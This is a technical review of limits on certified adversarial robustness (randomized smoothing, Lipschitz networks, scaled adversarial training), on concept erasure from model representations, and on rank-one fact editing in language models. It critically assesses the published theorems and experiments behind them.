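Cohen and colleagues suspected that noise from other distributions might give similar robustness guarantees for other distances. In early 2020, three groups published results against this idea for the l-infinity distance.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every value. For example, a classifier might look only at a picture's total brightness. Random noise mostly cancels in the total, leaving a standard deviation of σ√d, but an attacker who adds ε to every value raises the total by εd. An ε of order σ/√d is therefore enough to change the result of the vote. For a vote of 99% to 1%, the paper's bound implies that no noise of this kind can certify robustness to an ε above 7.1σ/√d, about three times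 what Gaussian noise achieves. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 dimensions, that limit is 2.3/255.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if a noise distribution protects every base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size, its variance must grow in proportion to the input dimension d for at least 99% of pixels. This holds even if the noise is correlated between pixels. They concluded that the noise must eventually overwhelm the image as d grows, and that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 certificate by √d gives a nearly optimal ℓ∞ certificate.

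Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that if a certificate uses only the shares of the vote, its l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and its l1 and l2 radii cannot grow with the dimension d. This holds even if the noise depends on the image. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier could avoid these limits. They cite one such method, which was 100 times slower.

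Yang and colleagues also assume that the smoothed classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more. They consider this very mild. But two pictures are a distance of 1 apart in l-infinity if a single pixel value is fully dark in one and fully bright in the other, and a photograph classifier doesn't need to distinguish such pictures.

The fall in the table assumes that a larger picture tolerates no more noise per value than a small one. This assumption can fail when a picture is enlarged by copying pixels. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side turns each pixel into a block of 49 copies. If the classifier averages each block, the noise shrinks by a factor of 7, so the classifier can tolerate noise 7 times as strong with the same vote. The l2 certificate and √d then both grow 7-fold, so the l-infinity certificate stays at 5.4/255. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from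 the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts that Cohen and colleagues had expected larger pictures to tolerate more noise.

Real photographs contain more detail at higher resolution, and classifiers need some of it. Researchers have not raised the noise much for larger images. The standard experiments in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) use noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 and 1 for ImageNet.

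For Gaussian noise, a published upper limit on the certified l2 radius does not shrink toward zero as the dimension d grows. The formula multiplies 5/√d by roughly the length of the noise, which is about σ√d, so the square roots cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any large number of dimensions. The 5/√d factor is easy to misread, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which cites the limit, concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows.

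### The record of certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Smoothing has made most of its progress in l2. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined an AI denoiser with an ordinary classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures against l2 changes of up to 0.5. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) improved on this approach by up to 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

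Such certificates remain small when converted to l-infinity. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies 92.0% of MNIST digits at an l2 radius of 1.25. Because each digit has 784 values, this radius covers l-infinity changes of up to 0.045, while the usual test on MNIST allows 0.3.

A network can also be certified if it is built with a known Lipschitz constant. If the winning class's score leads by m, and the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, then no l2 change shorter than m/K can alter the answer. This certificate takes one run of the network, compared with thousands per picture for smoothing, and has no chance of error. A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong because smoothing estimates the vote from a sample.

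*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly every standard network without attention layers has some finite Lipschitz constant, so the difficulty is finding it and getting useful certificates from it. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tighten the bound by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They trained networks of up to 2 billion parameters this way, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

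The table compares certified results with accuracy under actual attacks. The attack figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks, the newest of which date from 2024.

| Method | Pictures | Largest change allowed | Accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
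| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | Attacks |
| Adversarial training | ImageNet | l-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | Attacks |
| Smoothing (2022) | ImageNet | l2 0.5 | 71% | Certificate |
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | l2 0.14 | 81.7% | Certificate |
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | l2 0.42 | 55.8% | Certificate |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | l2 0.14 | 41.2% | Certificate |
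| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | l2 1 | 22.4% | Certificate |

The allowed changes differ greatly in size. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74, four times the larger radius certified by the Lipschitz network. Even at similar l2 lengths, certified accuracy is lower than accuracy measured under attack. The 20 networks on RobustBench's l2 track for CIFAR-10 withstand attacks of length 0.5 on 76% of pictures on average. Part of the gap may come from pictures on which the classifier is robust but the method cannot prove it, and part from attacks too weak to find changes that fool the classifier.

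Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47%, for Madry and colleagues' network, to 75.3%. The best robust network classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, about 6 points less than the best network without adversarial training. The average robust network on the same track trails that non-adversarial network by 12 points, and trails ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by about 8.

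The best ImageNet network on the leaderboard, a Swin-L, has about 200 million parameters, so the leaderboard cannot show whether tens of billions would help. Hu and colleagues come closer to testing the law of robustness, because they fix the Lipschitz constant and vary the network's size. On 400 ImageNet classes, a 16-fold increase in parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The gain is in the direction the law predicts, though larger networks often do better for other reasons too. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, going from 64 to 256 million parameters improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding synthetic images solved this problem, so the larger network had lacked data rather than parameters.

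### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic data, reduces to

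A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms vanish as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

Using the formula to divide computing power between model size and data produced 73.7% accuracy under attack, 3 points above the previous record. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computing but on more images, also beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to robustness. This does not contradict the law of robustness, which covers only networks that fit the noise in their training labels.

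The formula's E term, converted to accuracy, implies a ceiling near 90%. The formula implies that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. The study's best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The ceiling is extrapolated from networks that all scored below 75%, came from one family of designs and were trained with one method. A network with the same design as the study's best has since reached 75.3% using a different technique, so progress does not depend on scale alone.

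To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64% of these correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the pictures to be invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants made the same mistake as the network. The benchmark follows the corrupted-instance definition, so if an attack makes a horse look like a deer, the answer "deer" counts as an error, though it would not under the error-region definition. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to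 96.5%.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker support for a ceiling than it looks. The participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so perhaps a third of their errors were unrelated to the attack. The pictures were also designed to fool one particular network, and attacks on another could produce a higher or lower share of invalid pictures. The study does make a good case that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible, because a change of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to alter what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows. That reason has little to do with concentration of measure.

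### Does narrower scope explain how these limits fared?

The limits on smoothing have held up better than the "any classifier" theorems, partly because their scope is narrow. The "any classifier" theorems also need an assumption about how photographs are distributed (premise 3), and measurements contradict the versions that spread images over a sphere or cube. In smoothing, the engineer draws the noise from a distribution they chose, so the mathematics describes exactly what the program does. To be general, the method also needs certificates that hold for every base classifier, so a proof can use an artificial classifier that depends only on total brightness, even if nobody would train one.

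Blum and colleagues also rely on an assumption about photographs when they infer that the noise must drown out the picture. A theorem about noise cannot determine how much noise a picture can tolerate, because that depends on how redundant its pixels are.

The law of robustness is also narrower than the 2018 theorems, since it allows a classifier to be robust if it is large enough, and this has helped protect it from refutation. But it still assumes isoperimetry in the data, and its forecast of the model size needed for ImageNet varies by a factor of 2,000 depending on the effective dimension and the number of images.

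## Limits on erasing a concept from a model

Engineers sometimes want a model to stop using a concept, such as an applicant's gender in a hiring tool. Concept erasure attempts this by editing the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, while leaving the rest of their content intact. Arguments that this is impossible usually start from superposition and claim that if features share directions, deleting one must damage others. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, which suggests that features in such directions would hardly disturb each other. The damage therefore depends on how much the features of a trained network overlap.

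### Linear erasure is achievable

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds the results, and decides by the total. Linear erasure stops such classifiers from detecting a concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this works exactly when every class has the same average vector. If the representations of women's and men's biographies have the same average vector, no linear classifier can tell the two groups apart better than one that always gives the same answer.

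One direction of the proof uses the fact that the usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. For a linear classifier, that average score is the score of the class's average vector. So if all classes share one average vector, giving the same answer for every input does at least as well as any linear classifier.

"No better" here means no better on convex losses, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two classes have equal averages, the way a linear score ranks inputs can still carry information about their class. Suppose every member of one class scores 0, while 90% of the other class score 1 and the rest score −9. Both averages are 0, yet a random member of the second class outranks a member of the first 90% of the time. If the classes are equally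 common, a cut-off at 0.5 would label 95% of inputs correctly, but logistic regression would not find that cut-off.

The LEACE method equalises the averages in three steps. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions along which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. If W is the rescaling matrix, W⁺ the matrix that undoes it and P the projection onto the differences between the rescaled averages, a vector x becomes

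x − W⁺PW(x − m),

where m is the overall average. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this one achieves linear erasure with the smallest mean squared change.

The number of directions LEACE removes to erase a concept depends on the number of classes, not the width of the network. The averages of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions, so LEACE removes only one for a yes/no concept. BERT, a language model from 2018, has representations of 768 numbers, and LEACE removes 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 directions, and classifiers could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

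Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model did much more harm, raising its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69, so the harm came from losing that information, not from the number of dimensions removed. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting from word frequencies alone.

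### Keeping one direction while deleting another

LEACE keeps the overall change small, but it does not promise that any particular other feature will survive. Suppose feature A has direction u and feature B has direction v, both of length 1, with a cosine of r between them. An engineer wants a linear map that leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any such map must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

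1/√(1 − r²).

The part of u perpendicular to v is u − rv, which has length √(1 − r²). A map that keeps u and deletes v turns this shorter vector into u, which has length 1.

The stretching also amplifies noise and any other features that lie partly along the same vector. Projecting out v without stretching avoids this but makes A weaker. The table shows both drawbacks.

| Cosine between A and B | Least amplification if A stays intact | Share of A's length left by simple projection |
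|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 1.0001 | 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 14% |
| 1 | Impossible | 0% |

A cosine of 0.016 is typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and at that angle erasing one barely affects the other. More dimensions make random directions easier to separate, so high dimension helps here. Erasing one feature seriously damages another only when training has placed the two close to the same line.

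The bound covers one pair of features. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the features other than B usually span the whole space. When they do, a linear map that leaves all of them unchanged must leave every vector unchanged, including v, so it cannot delete B even if all the cosines are tiny. Projecting out v does delete B, but it changes the other features slightly, shortening each nearly perpendicular one by only about 0.01%.

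Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B pointing in opposite directions. Before the edit, the network's B output was higher for an input containing B than for one without it 85% of the time. LEACE lowered this to 50%, which is chance, but the mean squared error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.044. A network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so the edit destroyed A along with B.

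Training only the B output to stay inactive did not harm A. But the representation still contained B, and restoring the B output's bias, a single number, brought ranking accuracy back up from about 50% to 82%.

Networks can learn such opposite pairs without anyone imposing them. When the networks learned their own geometry, A and B had a cosine below −0.9 in 5% of runs. That share rose to 48% when the researchers made A and B appear together as rarely as their setup allowed. This setting also changed how often each feature appeared, so the rise may not be due only to A and B appearing together less often.

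### How much information perfect erasure can keep

Linear erasure can leave a concept detectable by nonlinear classifiers. For example, if members of one class have the value 1 or −1 with equal probability and members of the other have 0, both classes average 0, but the absolute value separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore examines how much of the original representation can survive an edit that leaves no information about the concept for any classifier to find.

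The entropy H(X), measured in bits, is roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to identify a representation X, and H(X|A) is the number still needed by someone who already knows the concept A. Perfectly erasing A can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about X.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely representations, half for women and half for men. Identifying one takes 10 bits, or 9 for someone who knows the gender, so an edit that completely erases gender can keep at most 9 bits. A simple way to keep all 9 is to pair each woman's representation with a man's and replace both with a label for the pair. The label has 512 equally likely values and is independent of gender.

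To prove the limit, let Z be the edited representation. The edit uses only X, so Z has no more information about X and A together than about X alone. That information is the sum of Z's information about A, which is zero, and its information about X once A is known, which is at most H(X|A).

For a yes/no concept, the unavoidable loss is at most one bit of information, however wide the representation is. The limit also applies to imperfect erasure. In the example, an edit that keeps 9.5 bits must reveal at least half a bit about gender.

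The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that no representation belongs to two groups. The paper defends the first assumption by noting that English has finitely many words, so a collection of word vectors is finite. This argument suits a fixed dictionary better than the internal states of a model that reads arbitrary text. If representations vary continuously, H(X|A) is infinite and the theorem places no limit on erasure.

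If the groups are disjoint, one can always work out the gender from the representation. But many biographies don't reveal gender, so a realistic representation could belong to either group. The short proof above does not need disjoint groups, so the limit still holds. When the groups overlap, however, erasure has less to remove, and the loss is smaller than the full entropy of the concept.

Counting bits also doesn't show which bits are useful. If every nurse in the data is a woman, a representation that reveals nothing about gender cannot reveal that someone is a nurse. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) derive the same limit as bit counting for a concept that is independent of everything else worth keeping. They acknowledge that when the concept is entangled with that other information, it may be impossible to erase the one completely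 and preserve the other perfectly.

### A bound for overlapping concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tried to measure this entanglement between related concepts. They studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes pictures from written prompts, and asked how erasing the concept of horses affects the model's pictures of donkeys.

Each prompt produces a vector of activations at a chosen layer and step of the picture-making process. The region of a concept consists of the vectors for all prompts whose pictures show it. Wang and colleagues thicken each region by a fixed radius and define the entanglement coefficient κ as the share of the target's thickened region, by volume, that other concepts' thickened regions also cover. If ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after erasure, and γ is the average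 distance that the erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, then the bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The constant L comes from the first assumption: the probability that a picture shows a concept changes by at most L times the distance that the activations move. The second assumption is that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. The proof combines them as follows:

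1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region always produced a horse. Afterwards it does so with a probability of at most ε.
2. By the first assumption, its activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, and activations there must move equally far.
4. If at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in this overlap, the average movement for those prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

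Wang and colleagues checked the first assumption by varying prompts and found that it held with L = 0.174 for every pair they tried. But they compared prompts only within the unedited model, while the proof requires the assumption to hold between the original model and the edited one. An edit to a later layer could stop the model from drawing horses without changing the measured activations.

### From shared volume to actual prompts

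Step 4 relies on a third assumption, which appears only in the appendix with the full proof. The assumption is that the overlap contains at least as large a share of the prompts about other concepts as it does of the volume. This is premise 3 of the common argument, applied to prompts instead of photographs.

The assumption is implausible when the set of concepts is large. The coefficient κ is a share of the horse region, while γ is an average over prompts about all other concepts. The study's vocabulary has 65 concepts, and only seven of the other 64 counted as close neighbours of the horse. Even if every prompt about those seven fell in the overlap, they would make up only 11% of the prompts about other concepts, far below the 81% that the estimated κ for horse requires. The experiments avoid this mismatch by averaging over neighbours alone, but that does not justify the assumption, because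 a small region can lie entirely inside a much larger one. The smaller region's κ is then 1, although few of the larger concept's prompts fall in it.

Volume is also a poor guide to overlap in high dimensions. Two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.2 apart share most of their volume in three dimensions but only about 0.15% of it in 1,000. Wang and colleagues could not compute volumes, so they took 50 prompts per concept and counted how many of the target concept's vectors lay close to a vector from a neighbouring concept. The resulting share of prompts estimates the share of volume only if the prompts are spread evenly over the region.

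Step 3 also has a problem. Under the first assumption, a prompt that always produces a horse and a prompt that never does must have activations at least 1/L apart. A prompt that reliably produces a donkey is therefore at least as far from every horse prompt as erasure needs to move the horse prompts. The horse and donkey regions overlap only because of the thickening, and the assumptions don't require an edit to move a donkey prompt that wasn't producing horses. The proof uses continuity to extend the minimum movement to the thickened region, but continuity guarantees this only very close to the original region.

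The theorem therefore does not prove that erasing a concept must damage its neighbours. The measured link between overlap and damage is evidence that does not depend on the proof.

### Thirteen ways to erase a horse

Wang and colleagues tried thirteen erasure methods on five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. For each target, they used prompts that named it, indirect prompts that gave only its usual context (such as a jockey at a racetrack for horse) and prompts that named its neighbours. A CLIP classifier then labelled the pictures. The table gives averages over the targets, with neighbour accuracy as a percentage of its level before erasure.

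| Method | Named prompts that no longer show the target | Indirect prompts that still show it | Neighbour accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

SEOT, which adjusts the encoded prompt while the model runs, preserves neighbouring concepts, but indirect prompts can still produce the target. STEREO, which retrains the model against prompts designed to restore the target, nearly eliminates it but also removes most of its neighbours. No method averaged above 90% on named prompts while retaining more than 80% of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts.

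Erasing a concept does reduce accuracy on neighbouring concepts, but STEREO's results overstate how severe this trade-off has to be. SLD erased almost exactly as much as STEREO when prompts named the concept and more when they referred to it indirectly, and it retained over three times as much accuracy on neighbouring concepts.

STEREO does more damage when the estimated overlap, κ, is higher. It retained 32.0% of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts when erasing castle (κ = 0.27) and 1.8% when erasing dog (κ = 0.89). Cat, horse and bear fall between them in the expected order. But κ for the four animals varies only from 0.77 to 0.89, so most of the range is the gap between castle and the animals.

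Erasing castle with STEREO destroyed about two thirds of the accuracy on fortresses, palaces and similar buildings, although castle overlapped little with them. This damage was unnecessary, since other methods erased castle with much less of it. AdvUnlearn removed castles from every picture made from a prompt that named them and retained 83% of the accuracy on similar buildings. SEOT removed castles from 98% of such pictures and retained 98% of that accuracy.

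Wang and colleagues explain that STEREO learns two artificial word vectors that bring the castle back, then suppresses the whole plane they span, whether or not neighbouring concepts use it. The bound sets only a minimum on damage, so a method can do much more. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the rest of the STEREO evidence. If most of the damage at low overlap comes from STEREO suppressing more than it must, much of the damage at high overlap may too.

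They also argue that STEREO is close to the bound, because one value of L fits its results on all five targets. The results for cat make this doubtful. AdvUnlearn erased cats more completely than STEREO did, yet it moved the neighbours' activations less than half as far. If L is the same for both methods, STEREO moved those activations more than twice as far as the bound requires. If L differs between methods, the bound does not set a common limit for them.

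Castle's low overlap depends partly on the step, layer and model used to measure it. The estimate of 0.27 comes from halfway through image generation, but at step 10 of 50 the overlap is 0.77, close to the 0.80 for horse. It ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers, and is 0.72 in the newer generator SDXL. The ranking of the targets is more stable than the values, so Wang and colleagues rely on it.

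Five more targets had overlaps between those of castle and the animals. From snake, with a κ of 0.37, to car, with 0.83, the average neighbour accuracy retained by four methods fell from 65.0% to 58.8%. Damage rose with overlap, as expected, but by less than a fifth while overlap more than doubled. The individual results are better evidence for κ. Among those published, methods exceeded both 90% erasure and 80% neighbour accuracy only on castle or snake, the two targets with the least overlap.

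### Does a concept occupy as many dimensions as an eraser removes?

Another impossibility argument is based on iterative nullspace projection, which deletes directions until classifiers can no longer detect the concept. If this takes dozens or hundreds of directions, the concept seems to be spread over that many dimensions, and removing it must also remove a lot of other information.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, show that the iterative erasure count depends on the choice of coordinates. In one example, S and N are independent quantities, each following a bell curve around zero, and the concept is whether S is positive. If the representation is (S, N), a linear classifier uses S. Deleting S leaves only N, which is unrelated to the concept, so the count is one.

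The same information can also be stored as (S + N, N). A classifier then recovers S by subtracting the second number from the first, which uses the direction (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves only S + 2N, from which a new classifier can guess the concept correctly 65% of the time. The method therefore has to delete a second direction, which brings the count to two. But the concept hasn't changed, and a single edit can still erase it by subtracting S from the first number, which leaves (N, N).

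In a four-dimensional example with a two-number concept, a similar change of coordinates raises the number of dimensions removed from two to all four. When Jin and colleagues ran a practical version of the procedure on large samples, it stopped after one deletion in all 20 runs with the original coordinates, but needed at least two in all 20 runs for each of five mixed versions. The count stays the same only if the rule for measuring angles changes along with the coordinates. LEACE's rescaling step has this effect, which helps explain how it needed to remove 17 dimensions where the iterative method removed 360.

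The opposite mistake is to assume that deleting one direction removes the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear classifiers to read quantities such as bracket nesting depth from small sequence models. Jiang then deleted the direction each classifier used and trained a new classifier on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new classifier came within 0.02 of the original accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This can happen if a network stores the same value twice, because deleting one copy leaves the other intact.

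The concept could still be recovered after Jiang deleted all K − 1 directions that a K-class classifier used. LEACE also removes at most K − 1 dimensions, but it achieves linear erasure. The choice of edit explains the difference, because the directions a classifier uses need not be the ones along which the class averages differ.

Jiang then used iterative projection to delete directions until linear classifiers failed, where that was possible. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were deleted. The models therefore relied on something in the deleted subspace. But the result does not show that erasing the concept required deleting the whole subspace, since a better-chosen edit might have removed the same information with fewer dimensions.

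### How close nonlinear erasers come to chance

*LEACE* also conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier while leaving the rest of a representation intact. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method that cannot decrypt it could not identify what to remove.

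Erasing a concept from trained networks has proved easier than in this worst case. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) start from the idea that natural representations occupy only a thin part of the space. Their method trains a nonlinear classifier to detect the concept and finds the change to each representation that would most affect the classifier's answer. It then applies only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar natural representations vary. It repeats this many times, periodically training a new classifier to find what remains of the concept. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes the main difference in how the classes spread around their averages.

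The tests covered 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Leakage is how many percentage points more accurate a newly trained nonlinear classifier is than always guessing the most common class. Each column shows the results for one limit on how far the edit may lower accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession after erasing gender.

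| Method | Leakage, control loss up to 1 point | Up to 3 points | Up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Not every case reached chance, even though the average was 0.0. MANCE++ stayed within a limit of 3 points in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, and in 32 of those the classifier was within half a point of chance. The shape of the data helped MANCE++ erase the concepts. When Avitan and colleagues let the edits leave the natural directions, leakage was 6 to 10 points and far fewer edits stayed within the limits.

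Obliviator, the previous leading nonlinear method, performed worst where the concept and the control were correlated. With a limit of 5 points, it reduced gender prediction to chance in none of the 13 language models, while MANCE++ did so in 12.

Simai and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that here compresses a representation into a version that should be independent of gender, then reconstructs the original from that version plus the gender. Since the reconstruction receives the gender separately, the compressed version can discard it and keep everything else. On BERT biographies, classifiers could then identify gender about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. When Obliviator leaked as much information about gender, classifiers identified profession only 56% of the time, or 61% when Obliviator was trained with profession labels.

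The autoencoder did not always reduce classifiers' accuracy on the erased concept to chance. On LLaMA representations, classifiers still identified gender about 63% of the time, while accuracy on profession was about 81%.

These results don't refute the conjecture in *LEACE*, which covers all nonlinear classifiers. The MANCE tests used a small network with 128 hidden units, and a stronger classifier might recover more of the erased concept. Avitan and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best stopping point for each method, which makes leakage look somewhat lower than it would on new data. The theoretical guarantee from Simai and colleagues requires perfect independence, which training only approximates.

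### Dimension or overlap

The MANCE tests on photographs of faces come close to separating the effects of dimension and overlap. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes, such as "wearing lipstick", from CLIP representations. They measured the damage separately for the five other attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. The representations had the same number of dimensions in both cases.

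Increasing the correlation of the controls was enough on its own to make erasure much harder. MANCE++ could keep the damage within one point for 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the least correlated, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. With a limit of three points, it could do so for all 40 and for 34, respectively.

| Limit | What the number of dimensions does | What determines the cost |
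|---|---|---|
| Linear erasure | Does not affect how many directions must go | The number of classes, and how much the model relies on the concept |
| Amplification | Makes random directions easier to separate | The cosine between the two features |
| Information | Does not appear in the formula | How much of the useful information also reveals the concept |
| Entanglement | Does not appear in the formula, but makes volume a poor measure of overlap | The measured overlap, which predicts damage only roughly, and the choice of method |
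| Erasure counts | Caps the count | The coordinates and the procedure |

High dimension alone does not make clean erasure impossible. In the amplification bound, it helps the engineer. The serious side effects arise where a network's training or data has linked two concepts.

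## Limits on editing single facts in a language model

Fact editing is narrower than concept erasure. It aims to change a model's answer to one question, such as where a university is, without changing anything else. Retraining a large model to correct one fact would cost too much, so researchers write the correction directly into the model's weights.

Two arguments about how far editing can go start from the fact that random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, but they reach opposite conclusions. The pessimistic argument is that every edit slightly alters every other fact, and these changes add up until the model breaks. One estimate puts the limit at about 13 edits. The optimistic argument is that an edit almost never affects an unrelated prompt.

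### A fact edit as a rank-one change

Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats the last weight matrix W of one MLP as a memory. When the model processes "University of Washington", the first half of the block computes a list of numbers called a key, k. Multiplying the key by W gives a second list, the value, which carries information such as the university's city to later layers.

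To change the city, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then alters W so that k produces v*. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simple form of the altered matrix:

W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk).

Here kᵀk is the squared length of the key. The added matrix has rank one, so it can shift outputs only along the direction of the intended change, v* − Wk.

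For the edited key k, the new matrix gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is exactly v*. For any other key q it gives

Wq + (v* − Wk) · (kᵀq)/(kᵀk).

The second term is the interference. If the two keys have the same length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the edit changes the other fact's value by that cosine times the intended change. The interference is zero when the keys are perpendicular and equals the full intended change when they are identical.

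The cosine between two random keys in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64, so each edit also changes an unrelated value by about 1.6% of the edit's size. If these side effects all push the value in the same direction, 64 edits move it as far as a deliberate edit would. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so it takes 4,096 edits to move the value that far.

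### Superposition and overlapping keys

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) argues that this overlap is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

They start from ROME's full formula, which takes account of how ordinary keys vary. If K is a matrix whose columns are the keys of existing knowledge and C is KKᵀ, the overlap

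p(k, q) = kᵀC⁻¹q/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

takes the place of the cosine. It measures how far two keys overlap after a rescaling that makes ordinary keys vary equally in every direction, much like the first step of LEACE. After n edits, the value of an untouched fact has moved by the sum, over all the edits, of the overlap times the intended change. If every overlap is zero, editing does no damage.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among 128 facts in 11 models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of several sizes. Every layer of every model had some non-zero overlaps. But the overlaps averaged zero, and most were very close to it. In larger models, they clustered more tightly around zero.

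Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits and tends to infinity. Linear growth requires the interference from separate edits to point in a similar direction, but overlaps that average zero are more likely to cancel. Small overlaps also don't prove that a model has run out of dimensions, since random directions overlap slightly even when the space has room for perpendicular ones.

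The few large overlaps matter more. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, seven of the 8,128 pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest was 0.13. Editing one fact in any of these seven pairs would change the other just as much. Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to related meaning, as with two native speakers of Russian, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Spelling is probably a better explanation, because Hu and colleagues read each key at the last fragment of the name, and the first layer has barely combined that fragment with the words before it. "Mac OS X 10.1" matches "Windows 8.1", and the pair at 0.13 is "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000".

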